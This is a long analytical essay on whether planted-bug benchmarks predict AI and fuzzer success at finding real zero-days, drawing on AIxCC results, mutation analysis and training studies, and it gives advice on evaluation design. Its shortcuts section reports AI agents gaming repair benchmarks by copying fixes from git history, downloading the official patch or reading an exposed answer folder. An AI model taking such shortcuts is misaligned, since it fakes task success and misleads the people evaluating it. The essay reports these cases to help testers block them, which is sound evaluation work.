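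### Planted and real finds by team

The 86% is the combined result of seven systems. The table shows how many vulnerabilities (planted and real combined) each system demonstrated with a correct PoV and how many points it earned for them.

| Team | Vulnerabilities demonstrated | PoV points in C | PoV points in Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | 52.6 | 27.0 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 | 49.1 | 21.1 |
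| Theori | 34 | 22.7 | 31.6 |
| Trail of Bits | 28 | 31.0 | 21.3 |
| FuzzingBrain | 28 | 22.6 | 29.7 |
| Shellphish | 28 | 31.4 | 16.5 |
| Lacrosse | 1 | 1.5 | 0.0 |

Team Atlanta found 43 vulnerabilities, so it found at most 68% of the 63 planted ones. The true share must be lower, because Team Atlanta also received the award for the most real vulnerabilities. Any one of these systems run alone would probably miss far more than the 14% of planted vulnerabilities that all seven missed together.

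The planted C bugs suited fuzzers well, as the result of 42-b3yond-6ug shows. Its system searched for bugs by fuzzing and conventional program analysis, and used language models only for supporting work such as generating seed inputs, yet it came close to Team Atlanta in C. In Java it fell well behind Theori and FuzzingBrain, which relied more on language models to find bugs. The Java comparison is fairer than the C one because the organisers released all but one of the planted Java bugs in the first two phases, when most systems were still running.

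According to FuzzingBrain's *Our Key Achievements*, six of the team's 28 vulnerabilities were real, which leaves 22 planted ones. Its system found 35% of the planted bugs and either 24% or 33% of the real bugs that any team found, depending on whether those total 25 or 18. The share of real bugs would be lower if the total included those that every team missed. Other teams also found four of the six real bugs.

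All seven teams found at least one real vulnerability. Tyler Nighswander of Theori says in DARPA's podcast that his team had been fairly confident about the planted problems but were surprised by the real bugs. The teams have since found dozens more real vulnerabilities in other software.

The teams with the most Java points also did well on real Java bugs. DARPA gave Theori the award for finding the most real Java vulnerabilities, and FuzzingBrain reports a badge for the most PoVs of real Java bugs. Both can be true if FuzzingBrain submitted several PoVs for the same bug. But real bugs also earned PoV points, so a team that found more of them would rank higher in the table even if it did no better on planted bugs. Testing whether teams that are better at finding planted bugs are also better at finding real ones would require separating the two kinds for every team and excluding the tasks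 each system missed because it had crashed.

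## Does success on planted bugs predict the discovery of unknown ones?

Results on planted bugs could transfer to unknown ones in four ways. Tools could detect both kinds at the same rate, or they could merely rank in the same order on both. A good score on planted bugs could show that a tool has at least the minimum ability to find some zero-days. And a model that practises on planted bugs could become better at work on real ones. The four claims need different evidence:

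| Transfer | Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | A tool that finds 60% of planted bugs also finds about 60% of unknown organic ones | Organic bugs in the same programs that the testers know about and the tool has never seen |
| Ranking | The tool that finds more planted bugs also finds more unknown ones | Several tools that search for planted bugs, then hunt in the same real software with equal time and money |
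| Minimum ability | A tool with a certain score on planted bugs can find some zero-days | Real hunts by tools with scores above and below that level |
| Training | Practice on planted bugs makes a model better at finding unknown ones | The same model with and without the practice, in the same real hunt |

Planted bugs can show which of two tools is better at finding organic bugs without predicting how many either will find. Suppose tool A finds 80% of the planted bugs and 8% of the organic ones, while tool B finds 40% and 4%. Tool A finds more of both kinds, and both tools can find some zero-days, but their success rates on organic bugs are a tenth of their rates on planted ones.

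### Estimating how many bugs are left

If the rate transfers, testers can estimate how many organic bugs a program contains. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed this method, called fault seeding, in the early 1970s. Testers plant *S* bugs, and a search then finds *s* of them and *n* organic bugs. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the estimated organic total is

*N* = *n* × *S* / *s*

In the AIxCC final, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted bugs and 25 organic ones. If they found organic bugs at the same rate as planted ones, the code contained 25 × 63 / 54, or about 29, organic bugs. With the 70 planted bugs that DARPA first announced, the estimate is 32. Only four to seven organic bugs would then remain in all the code that the systems examined.

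That is hard to believe. The 24 projects contain about 9.6 million lines of code, based on the sizes Cen Zhang and colleagues list. (DARPA's figure of 54 million seems to count a project again for every task based on it.) One researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer alone. The estimate for the C projects is even harder to believe. The systems found 36 to 38 of the 40 planted C bugs and, by DARPA's August 2025 count, six real ones. The formula then implies that 14 C projects, including Wireshark with its 4.9 million lines, contain less than one undiscovered vulnerability in total.

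Later discoveries also contradict the estimate. After the contest, FuzzingBrain kept searching open-source software and reported eight more vulnerabilities in four of the contest's projects: three each in PDFBox and the web server library Mongoose, and one each in curl and libxml2. Developers may have added some of the flawed code after the contest. The curl flaw bypasses a login check, so it probably causes no crash and wouldn't have counted in AIxCC. Even so, one team found more vulnerabilities in four projects than the formula estimates remained in all 24.

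Bundt and colleagues ran fuzzers on three programs that contained at least 50 organic bugs. The fuzzers found none of them, so the formula wrongly gives a total of 0.

### Where the assumption fails

In AIxCC, planted and organic bugs weren't equally easy to find. Under the contest's rules, an organic bug counted only if a harness reached it and it caused a crash, so at best the formula estimates the number of such bugs.

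Even among those, the planted bugs were easier to find in some ways. Unlike the organic bugs in many of the projects, they hadn't survived years of fuzzing. Some were in new code, such as curl's support for the invented protocols that Stenberg describes. Thirty of the 63 were in delta scans, which pointed the systems to the changed code. Seven of the 24 projects contained no planted bugs, so for those the formula uses a detection rate from other programs.

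The true total therefore depends on how much harder the organic bugs were, which nobody knows:

| Chance of finding an organic bug, compared with a planted one | Share of organic bugs found | Estimated organic total |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 86% | 29 |
| Half | 43% | 58 |
| A tenth | 8.6% | 292 |
| A hundredth | 0.86% | 2,917 |

The 25 real discoveries fit every row. If planted bugs are easier to find, the figure of 29 is a rough minimum.

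A few of the 63 scored bugs were genuine zero-days, but that hardly changes the estimate. If there were three and the systems found them all, they would have found 51 of 60 planted bugs and 28 organic ones, which gives an estimated total of 33 organic bugs.

The organisers knew about those few zero-days and the teams didn't, which is what a test of the rate claim needs. But three bugs would be far too few, because a system that finds half of all organic bugs would find all three one time in eight. OSS-Fuzz had already found some of the zero-days.

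### Comparing fuzzers by the mutants they kill

A ranking can transfer even if the rate doesn't. Software testers have long relied on something similar in mutation analysis, where they judge tests by how many mutants (slightly altered copies of a program) the tests detect, or "kill". Görz, Mathis and colleagues, in *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis*, used this method to compare fuzzers. Their example is a length check:

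```c
unsigned int len = message_length(msg);
if (len < MAX_BUF_LEN)
    copy_message(msg);
```

One mutant drops the word `unsigned`, so the program can misread a very large length as a negative number, which passes the check. Another replaces `<` with `>=`. A third adds 16 to the limit, so it accepts messages that are slightly too long.

The case for mutants rests on two hypotheses. The first is that programmers are competent, so a faulty program differs only slightly from a correct one. The second, the coupling effect, is that tests that detect simple faults will very probably detect complex ones too. If both are true, a fuzzer that kills more mutants should also find more real bugs. Görz and colleagues go further and argue that the number of surviving mutants closely tracks the number of bugs still in the program. They treat it as an ordinal measure, showing which number is larger but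 not by how much.

The researchers wrote 31 mutation rules, based on common programming errors, the CWE catalogue and recent CVEs, and applied them to seven test programs built from curl, Guetzli and four other projects. This produced 141,278 mutants. A mutant counted as killed if an input crashed it but not the original program. Fuzzing each mutant separately would have taken too long, so they worked in two phases. First, each fuzzer ran on the unmodified program for 48 hours, and they tried the resulting inputs on the mutants. Then the fuzzer had an hour to kill each remaining mutant. To save more time, they combined mutations that no input reached together, which left 37,146 programs to fuzz. The comparison took 16 years of processor time.

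| Fuzzer | Mutants reached | Mutants killed |
|---|---|---|
| AFL++ | 30.9% | 8.8% |
| honggfuzz | 30.4% | 8.7% |
| AFL | 24.6% | 8.4% |
| libFuzzer | 25.9% | 7.5% |

The researchers examined 100 surviving mutants by hand and judged that only five could crash. Another 84 changed the program's behavior in ways unlikely to cause a crash, and 11 behaved exactly like the original. The low percentages therefore don't mean that fuzzers miss over 90% of vulnerabilities. Adding a sanitizer raised AFL++'s share only from 8.8% to 9.1%.

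The test also mostly measures coverage. Inputs from the first phase, before the fuzzers had seen any mutants, accounted for 97.5% of all kills. A fuzzer that is good at working out how to trigger a difficult bug would therefore score little better on this test, even though some real bugs, such as the OpenSSL one in Magma, are much harder to trigger than to reach.

### Do mutants stand in for real bugs?

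To connect their mutants to real vulnerabilities, Görz and colleagues checked by hand whether one of their rules could undo the fix for each of 100 recent CVEs in C and C++ code. A rule could do so for 71 of them, but in some of these cases the mutation also broke the program. For example, the fix for CVE-2022-39190, a Linux flaw, rejects certain invalid requests. Reversing its condition lets those requests through again but makes the program refuse the valid ones.

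The 71% shows that simple rules can recreate many real vulnerabilities, but not that the fuzzer that kills the most mutants also finds the most vulnerabilities, because the researchers didn't run the fuzzers on the 100 CVEs. The main experiment couldn't show this either. The researchers deliberately chose programs that had no known faults and didn't crash in 48 hours of fuzzing, so there were no discoveries of unplanted bugs to compare with the mutant kills.

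Older studies compared mutants with real faults, but they used ordinary test suites. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, found that test suites detected mutants about as readily as real faults. Hand-planted faults were harder to detect than real ones, the opposite of what Bundt and colleagues later found for LAVA's bugs. But all the real faults in the 2005 study came from one program.

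*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) examined 357 real faults from five Java programs. Test suites that killed more mutants also tended to detect more real faults, and differences in code coverage didn't explain this. About 73% of the real faults were coupled to at least one common type of mutant.

Görz and colleagues cite both studies, and a third, as evidence that detecting mutants goes together with detecting real faults. But the third, *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018), found only weak correlations between the two when it compared test suites of the same size. A larger suite detects more mutants and more real faults because it contains more tests, so the two scores rise together even if mutants are a poor guide to which faults a given test will detect.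 Running time and computing power can have the same effect on bug finders. A tool running on ten times as many machines will probably find more planted bugs and more zero-days, even if its method is no better.

These studies also concern faults that make a program give wrong results, and tests written by people who know the correct results. They support the general idea that artificial faults can help compare testing methods, but they are weak evidence about fuzzers or AI models that search for vulnerabilities.

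### Do different benchmarks give the same ranking?

Görz and colleagues report that their results largely confirm earlier fuzzer rankings from Magma, FuzzBench and FixReverter's benchmark. AFL++, AFL and libFuzzer finished in that order in the mutant test and in FixReverter's benchmark, but three tools would finish in the same order by chance one time in six.

The gaps between the tools also vary across benchmarks. AFL++'s clear lead over AFL in FixReverter's benchmark shrinks to 5% in the mutant test and nearly disappears on most Magma programs. The top two fuzzers, AFL++ and honggfuzz, rank differently depending on the program. AFL++ killed more mutants in curl and a library for text patterns, while honggfuzz killed more in Guetzli and a font library. Someone using any of these benchmarks to choose a fuzzer would learn that AFL++ is a safe choice, but not how much it would help on their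 own software.

The comparison leaves out LAVA-M, where a disagreement is more likely. QSYM, which adds symbolic execution to AFL, did best on Bundt and colleagues' mostly LAVA-planted bugs. SymCC-AFL, which also combines AFL with symbolic execution, did only about as well as plain AFL on most Magma programs. These results come from different tools, so they aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that symbolic execution helps more with LAVA's bugs than with bugs developers made by accident.

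A thought experiment in the mutation paper shows how the location of bugs can reverse a ranking of fuzzers. Suppose a program reads data in JSON, a common text format. A fuzzer that makes random changes mostly produces invalid JSON, so it finds many bugs in the JSON reader and few in the rest of the program. Another fuzzer follows the rules of JSON, so its inputs get past the reader. If most of the test bugs are in the reader, the first fuzzer scores higher, even if it is worse at finding bugs deeper in the program.

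Görz and colleagues avoid this problem by spreading mutants over all the code, which is fairer than using a collection of bugs that happen to sit in one place. But organic vulnerabilities aren't spread evenly, and in well-tested programs they are most likely to survive in code that earlier tools didn't cover.

Agreement between benchmarks would be limited evidence, because none of them ranks fuzzers by the previously unknown bugs they find. Magma, FixReverter's benchmark and mutation analysis all use planted bugs, and FuzzBench originally ranked fuzzers by coverage. A fuzzer that covers more code will tend to do well on all four.

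AIxCC is closer to the right test, because seven systems searched the same software for both planted and real bugs. Team Atlanta demonstrated the most vulnerabilities overall and, according to Carney's slides, the most real ones, as the ranking claim predicts. But its system also kept running after some rivals had stopped, and a system that runs longer will find more of both kinds, just as a larger test suite does.

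### What FuzzingBrain's later discoveries show

The minimum-ability claim is that a tool that finds planted bugs will also find some unknown ones. This is much weaker than claiming that its success rate or ranking will be the same on both. FuzzingBrain is an example, since six of the 28 vulnerabilities it found in AIxCC were zero-days.

From October 2025 to February 2026, the team ran the system on other open-source software and reported 62 more vulnerabilities in 26 projects, including the printing system CUPS, the directory server OpenLDAP and the data format library Apache Avro. By February, maintainers had confirmed 43 of them and fixed 36. One was a memory overflow in simdutf, a text-conversion library that the JavaScript platform Node.js depends on.

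These are real discoveries, although some of the 62 are minor. At least five are memory leaks, in which a program fails to release memory it no longer needs. Two of the six CUPS entries appear, from their names, to concern fuzzing test programs rather than CUPS itself.

The results are consistent with the claim that a good AIxCC score predicts success at finding unknown vulnerabilities, but they don't establish it, because there was no comparison group. If a team with a very low score had searched the same 26 projects with the same time and money, the contest score would look like a useful predictor if that team had found 5 vulnerabilities to FuzzingBrain's 62, but not if it had found 60.

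The later campaign also required skills that the contest didn't test. AIxCC gave each system a project, working harnesses and 6 or 12 hours. In the campaign, the team chose widely used projects with gaps in their existing fuzzing. A language model wrote new harnesses for them, and fuzzers typically ran for more than 20 hours per target. The team also checked that each crash was a fault in the project rather than in the harness. A new harness can expose code that no fuzzer has run, where even an ordinary fuzzer may find bugs quickly. Running an ordinary fuzzer with the same harnesses would show how much the rest of the system contributed.

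A second team, 42-b3yond-6ug, demonstrated 41 vulnerabilities in AIxCC, many more than FuzzingBrain. OpenSSF, an industry group for open-source security, reports that the team has since found 22 more, 12 in and around the Linux kernel and 10 zero-days in other projects. That is fewer than FuzzingBrain has found since the contest. But the two teams chose different targets and probably spent different amounts of time and money, so this comparison, like FuzzingBrain's success, is weak evidence about whether finding planted bugs predicts finding unknown ones.

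The contest also cannot show what score a system would need to find real vulnerabilities, because all seven finalists found at least one, even Lacrosse, which finished last with 9.6 points. Bundt and colleagues' fuzzers come closest to a counterexample, but many of the organic bugs they missed were impossible to detect under the test conditions.

### Training on planted bugs to repair real ones

Planted bugs could also be useful for training, even if they are a poor measure of ability, because what a model learns from easy planted bugs might help it with harder real ones. CyberForge tested this by training models to repair vulnerabilities.

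Lbath and colleagues had two "teacher" models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma 4 31B, try to repair the planted bugs. They kept the records of successful attempts, 1,194 from GPT-5.4-mini and 880 from Gemma, and trained three Gemma models of different sizes to imitate them. They then tested these models on 150 real vulnerabilities from SEC-bench. The table gives the share that each model repaired:

| Model | Before training | Trained on Gemma's repairs | Trained on GPT-5.4-mini's repairs |
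|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B (smallest) | 6.0% | 10.7% | 9.3% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 8.7% | 16.0% | 16.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 58.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |

All six versions improved, by 3.3 to 14.7 percentage points, or 5 to 22 more repairs out of 150. The trained models also did better on PatchEval, a set of 230 real vulnerabilities in Go, JavaScript and Python, though one version gained only 0.2 points on PatchEval's stricter measure. All the planted bugs were in C and C++ programs, so the models must have learned something more general than the details of those programs.

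Part of what the models learned was to check their work. Before training, the 12B model made an edit and then tested it in 21% of cases. After training on Gemma's repairs, it did so in 83%, while its success rate in the cases where it tested an edit stayed about the same. Practice on any programming task with tests might teach this habit. The 31B model already tested its edits in 93% of cases before training. After training on GPT-5.4-mini's repairs, it solved 10 percentage points more of the cases in which it tested an edit, so it also seems to have become better at the repairs themselves. Separating the value of planted vulnerabilities from the value of practice in general would require training another copy of each model on the same number of ordinary bugs.

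The 12B model got worse at repairing real vulnerabilities after training on a small set of Gemma's repairs, but improved with larger sets. It repaired 8.7% of the vulnerabilities before this training, 3.6% after training on 220 repairs, 12.1% with roughly 440, and 16.0% with all 880. Lbath and colleagues suggest that 220 repairs were too few to teach the model how to carry out the task.

This is good evidence that practice on planted bugs can help models repair real ones. The researchers didn't test whether the trained models also became better at discovering vulnerabilities.

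### Training detectors on single functions

Lbath and colleagues, who developed AVIATOR, tested a task closer to discovery, in which a detector reads one function at a time and classifies it as vulnerable or safe. They trained four older detectors, much smaller than today's leading language models, with and without 5,000 functions in which AVIATOR had planted vulnerabilities. They then tested the detectors on real code from the BigVul and PrimeVul collections.

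Their measure was the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of warnings that are correct, with recall, the share of vulnerable functions that the detector finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The planted examples raised the F1 score by 21.8% on average. That is a relative increase, and the scores were low to begin with. In absolute terms, the average rose from 14.3 to 16.6 out of 100. The scores for PrimeVul also include a version in which the researchers simply repeated the real vulnerable examples during training:

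| Detector | BigVul, original data | BigVul, planted bugs added | PrimeVul, original data | PrimeVul, real examples repeated | PrimeVul, planted bugs added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 11.0 | 13.8 | 8.6 | 13.0 | 13.5 |
| ReVeal | 13.3 | 15.8 | 12.6 | 13.1 | 14.0 |
| LineVul | 12.4 | 16.4 | 23.1 | 22.9 | 23.2 |
| CodeT5 | 11.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 | 22.1 | 22.0 |

On PrimeVul, most of the gain comes from repeating real vulnerable examples. Real code contains far more safe functions than vulnerable ones, so a detector trained on it can do fairly well by rarely giving a warning. Repeating the vulnerable examples corrects this imbalance without any new bugs. The researchers also repeated real examples in the version with planted bugs, so the fair comparison is between the last two columns. There, the planted bugs added less than one point for every detector, and nothing for CodeT5.

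The gains on BigVul are larger, but that dataset is the less reliable test. Lbath and colleagues cite an audit in which only 25% of its labels were accurate, so a detector that agrees more often with those labels isn't necessarily better at recognising vulnerabilities.

Even the best result would be of little use in a search for zero-days. With planted bugs added, LineVul's precision on PrimeVul was 20% and its recall was 28%, so four out of five warnings were false and it missed almost three-quarters of the vulnerable functions.

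The difference between the CyberForge and AVIATOR results may come from the task as much as from the planted bugs. CyberForge's models could read the whole program, run it and test a change, while AVIATOR's detectors saw only one function at a time. The CyberForge paper cites two earlier studies in which training on single functions transferred poorly to realistic detection.

Correctly planted bugs aren't necessarily useful for training either. VGX, an older system that plants bugs by following patterns from real fixes, reports that about 90% of its attempts succeed, close to AVIATOR's 93%. Yet detectors trained with its bugs had an average F1 score of 14.0, slightly below the 14.3 they reached without planted bugs. VGX mostly changes single statements and covers 23 types of weakness, compared with AVIATOR's 133. VulScribeR, which uses a language model, succeeds in only an estimated 82% of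 attempts, but its bugs raised the average to 16.3, almost as high as AVIATOR's. For these detectors, the variety of planted bugs seems to have mattered more than a slightly higher success rate in planting them.

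## How should planted bugs be used to test an AI model's zero-day ability?

Leading AI models have already found real zero-days, so planted bugs aren't needed to prove that they can. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). Claude Mythos Preview later found thousands of zero-days. In October, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described five attacks that came from work with an unreleased model. One runs an attacker's code through Chrome after a single click, and another runs an attacker's code on Linux without the victim doing anything.

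Public disclosures of high- and critical-severity CVEs from notable organisations also rose, reaching about 1,300 in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos (Emberson, 2026, *Disclosed CVEs*).

Planted bugs can still help testers find out how many bugs such models miss and, before a new model's release, whether it has similar abilities.

### What planting adds to a real hunt

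The main advantage of planted bugs is that testers know how many there are. In one of Anthropic's tests without planted bugs, models try to crash open-source programs from OSS-Fuzz at about 7,000 entry points, and each crash gets a severity from 1 to 5. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* reports that Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5, where an attacker controls what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets. Mythos Preview is clearly the better model, but nobody knows how many of the targets contain such a serious bug, so the test can't show how many it missed.

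Planted bugs also make a test repeatable. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Anthropic found an improvement in vulnerability discovery. To measure such an improvement, a tester has to give the old and new models the same bugs, which is hard in a real hunt because maintainers keep fixing them.

Planted bugs are also much quicker to grade. A computer can run a PoV on the altered and original programs in minutes, whereas a person has to examine each report from a real hunt. When a model finds bugs faster than people can review them, many can go unchecked, as in the Help Net Security headline *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*.

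A planted bug exists only in the test copy and puts no users at risk, so testers don't have to warn anyone or wait for a patch before they publish. This advantage shrinks as models improve, because a strong model will also find bugs that were already in the program, and testers have to report those.

### What AI developers test now

In the system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic names four tests of cyber ability: ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym. At least three use real software without planted bugs. Anthropic explains that ExploitGym, which university researchers built with help from people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, contains 898 real vulnerabilities that developers have since patched. Help Net Security reports that every trial in the Firefox test starts from a known crash, and that the browser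 runs without some of its usual protections.

In *SEC-bench Pro*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduce a benchmark of 344 disclosed vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and two browser engines. An agent has to produce a working proof of vulnerability for each. The best agent they tested, running on GPT-5.5, succeeded on 58% of them. They report that OpenAI uses the benchmark to evaluate its newest models.

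Epoch AI warns against confusing the ability to discover vulnerabilities with the ability to exploit them. ExploitGym and the Firefox test mainly measure exploitation, since the model starts from a known flaw. The OSS-Fuzz test measures discovery, but the total number of bugs in the code is unknown. A good test with planted bugs would measure how many of a known number the model discovers.

Planted bugs already appear in many tests of AI models as capture-the-flag challenges. Lee and colleagues point out that these are often small or deliberately vulnerable programs, so they don't test whether a model can find bugs in a large one. Public challenges also leak into training data. In the SWE-Test paper, Shi and colleagues cite an analysis of one set, InterCode-CTF, in which a leading model showed signs of already knowing the solution in about 14% of cases. Mythos Preview scores close to the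 maximum on nearly all existing cyber benchmarks, according to *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter in its system card, so such tests can no longer show whether its successors are better.

### Shortcuts and how to block them

A language model can find a planted bug without analysing the code if it gets hold of the original program or the answer. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents, running in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, took such shortcuts while repairing real bugs. An agent looking for planted bugs could do the same.

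A model that has memorised a public program may find a planted bug by noticing that a line is missing. *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) cites a study of programming benchmarks in which success rates were up to 4.9 times higher on tasks that had leaked into the training data. The most reliable protection is to plant bugs in private code, or in code written after the model's training ended. Testers can also measure the problem by planting similar bugs in public and private programs of similar difficulty. If the model does much better on the public ones, memorisation is a likely reason.

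A model can look for a planted bug by comparing the altered program with the original, as models did with the chip designs from HackTheSilicon. The original may be on the web or on the test machine, for instance as an installed library. Testers should remove such copies and hide the bug among harmless changes, as Rostami and colleagues did.

**Version history.** In one case that Le and colleagues describe, the bug report mentioned an earlier problem with the same code. The agent searched the project's git history for that problem, found a change that matched the correct fix, and copied it almost line for line. The history would reveal even more about a planted bug if the tester's edit were the latest change. Le and colleagues replace the history with a single entry for the faulty version.

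But deleting the history also removes a legitimate way to find zero-days. VentureBeat describes how Claude found a bug in Ghostscript, a program that processes PostScript and PDF files, after fuzzing and manual analysis had found nothing. Claude read in the history that developers had added a missing length check in one file, then looked for other calls to the same function and found one that still lacked the check. A test without history can therefore underestimate a model. Testers could instead rewrite the history so that the planted flaw appears in the function's first version. This takes more work, but the model can then use the history as it would when looking for real zero-days.

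In another case, the agent's first four actions were web requests, and the fourth retrieved the official fix. Testers have to block the machine's network access, because a model without its search tool may still be able to download files from the command line.

Testers should keep the list of planted bugs and the clean copy of the code on a machine or disk that the agent can't reach. In an early version of their setup, Le and colleagues put the correct fix in a folder that the agent could read, and the agent opened the folder at once and produced an identical patch.

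*VEX-BENCH* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these safeguards. In each of its 75 real cases, a project uses a library with a known vulnerability, and the agent must decide whether the project is actually affected. Each agent works in an isolated container without the answers or the git history. The agents may search the web, because security experts worked out the answers themselves instead of taking them from existing online sources.

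That last choice wouldn't work for bugs planted in public software. Even if nobody has published the list of planted bugs, an agent with web access can find them by downloading the original program and comparing it with the altered one.

### How the setup changes the score

Le and colleagues also measured how much the information in the prompt affects the score. They had Claude Sonnet 4.0 repair 112 old bugs in C, C++, Go and Rust programs, and counted how often its patch stopped the crash:

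| Bugs | Information added | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 in C and C++ | How to build and test the program | 72.0% | 92.0% |
| 62 in Go | A short, readable program that triggers the bug | 69.4% | 95.2% |
| 25 in C and C++ | An input file that triggers the bug | 92.0% | 92.0% |

The build instructions added 20 percentage points, but that is only five bugs, and the researchers ran each version once. The readable trigger program made a difference of 16 bugs, so that result is more reliable. A binary input file didn't help, probably because it shows little about the cause of the crash and the model already had a sanitizer report.

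To test discovery, testers should give the model information about the program, such as build instructions, but not about the bug. An attacker can usually work out how to build an open-source program, so a model that fails for lack of build instructions may look less dangerous than it is. Testers should withhold any input that triggers the bug, because nobody hunting for a zero-day starts with one.

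Some setup problems are hard to notice. Claude Code uses a second, smaller model to check whether each command is safe. Le and colleagues had not made that model available, so every command waited about two minutes before running. On large projects, which require many commands, an agent could run out of time and appear to have failed.

### Counting bugs that nobody planted

A real program with planted bugs also contains organic ones. If the answer key lists only the planted bugs, a correct report of an organic one counts as a false alarm. *Beyond Single Bugs* acknowledges this problem. It used a language model to plant up to nine vulnerabilities in each of thousands of files from GitHub, and assumed that the files had no others.

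The error hardly shows in their results, because almost everything the models reported was on the list, and precision was above 99% in most of the tests. But the models were older ones, such as GPT-4o-mini, and the tests counted only the types of vulnerability, not their locations. A model that noticed only an organic overflow would therefore get credit for a planted one in the same file.

The problem becomes more serious as models improve. Suppose models A and B each make 20 reports about a program, and 15 of each model's reports describe planted bugs. Model A's other five reports are nonsense, while model B's describe genuine zero-days. Both get a precision of 75%, although B is far better. This can happen in practice. While building and running SEC-bench Pro, Lee and colleagues came across two zero-days in Google's V8 browser engine, one of which earned a $20,000 reward. A test that counts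 only the listed bugs would give no credit for such a discovery.

To avoid this, testers can run each PoV on the program with the planted bugs and on a clean copy, which is the same version without them:

| Program with planted bugs | Clean copy | How to count the report |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | No fault | A planted bug found |
| Fault | Same fault | A possible organic bug: count it separately, check it by hand and report it if genuine |
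| No fault | No fault | Unproven: a false alarm only if a reviewer shows that it's wrong |

It's simpler to plant one bug in each copy of the program, because if there are several, the tester also has to work out which one caused the fault.

SEC-bench Pro makes a similar comparison for real bugs by running each PoV on the faulty, fixed and latest versions. Lee and colleagues warn against automatically requiring a PoV to work before the fix and fail after it. Developers sometimes fix only one route to a flaw, so this rule would reject a PoV that uses another route and still works on the fixed version. Lee and colleagues instead have a language model judge the evidence. Planted bugs mostly avoid this problem because the tester knows exactly what changed and can undo all of it.

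Suppose a program has 40 planted bugs and a model makes 50 reports. Of these, 28 each demonstrate a different planted bug, 6 demonstrate organic bugs, and 16 have no working PoV. The model's detection rate is 28 out of 40, or 70%. Under the simple rule, 22 of the 50 reports would be false alarms. Under the rule in the table, at most 16 are, and a reviewer may find some of those correct too.

### Clean copies as controls

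Testers should also give the model clean copies of the code to search, without saying which copies have planted bugs. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* argues that nobody outside Anthropic can fully judge Mythos without knowing how often it flags sound code. Researchers who examined similar models found that a model can detect nearly every real bug and still report plausible but imaginary ones in patched code.

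Suppose testers plant bugs at 40 places in some code, and a model reports a bug at 32 of them but also at 12 of the same places in the clean copies. Its detection rate looks like 80%, but the 12 false reports show that it often flags such code even when nothing is wrong with it. A model that reports 24 of the planted bugs and flags only one of the clean places finds fewer bugs, but its reports are much more useful to a maintainer.

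The comparison with a clean copy should cover only the places where testers planted bugs, because the clean copy still has naturally occurring bugs elsewhere. To check reports about the rest of the program, testers need a proof of vulnerability (PoV) or a reviewer.

A third kind of copy, with harmless edits about as large as the planted bugs, can show whether the model detects vulnerabilities or just edited code. If the model flags the harmless edits nearly as often as the planted bugs, its score on the planted bugs mostly measures how well it detects edits.

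The proportion of clean cases also affects how to interpret a score. In VEX-BENCH, 70.7% of the projects are not affected by the vulnerability in question, so an agent could reach 70.7% accuracy by always answering "not affected". Shi, Tsien and colleagues therefore also measure how well agents identify the affected projects and whether they give the right reason.

### The case for doing without planting

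Shi and colleagues want to avoid both planted bugs and lists of known ones. They argue that synthetic bugs rarely have the depth of real ones, which may involve several functions and place complicated conditions on the input. Their benchmark, SWE-Test, instead measures a skill that bug hunters need: producing an input that makes a program take a particular branch. The target might be the call in this invented example:

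```c
if (len > 12 && checksum(data, len) == stored)
    read_extension(data, len);    /* the target */
```

The agent gets the program's source code and the location of the target. It has to work out which part of the input file ends up in `data`, make that part longer than 12 bytes and store the matching checksum. Grading is automatic because it only involves checking whether the program takes the branch.

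SWE-Test has 60 tasks in 16 real C and C++ programs. To find targets, the researchers ran the fuzzer AFL++ on the programs and recorded inputs that reached new branches. Each input proves that its target is reachable, and the researchers keep these inputs secret. The agent gets no feedback in one mode and can check how close an input comes to the target in the other.

The best model, Qwen3.8-Max, reached 50.0% of the targets without feedback and 55.0% with it. Across seven models using the same agent software, the averages were 19.3% and 36.4%. With feedback, the models reached the right function in 75.2% of attempts, but took the right branch in only 48.4% of those. Meeting the branch condition was therefore harder than reaching the function, as it was for fuzzers with some of Magma's bugs.

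In a third mode, five models looked for new branches and bugs in 11 programs, with 12 hours for each program. They started from inputs that a fuzzer had collected over 72 hours, so most of the easy code was already covered. Together they found 13 different bugs. This makes it possible to compare scores on the branch tasks with success in a real hunt:

| Model | Targets reached with feedback | Real bugs found |
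|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max (preview version in the hunt) | 55.0% | 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7% | 5 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 35.0% | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35.0% | 2 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 30.0% | 0 |

Apart from the tie, the order is the same in both columns, which would happen by chance about once in 60 times. Most planted-bug benchmarks have less direct evidence that their rankings transfer to real bugs. But the numbers are small, some models found the same bugs, and half the finds were in one program, the JavaScript engine QuickJS. The models were also looking for any kind of defect, including wrong results, so some of the bugs may not have been vulnerabilities.

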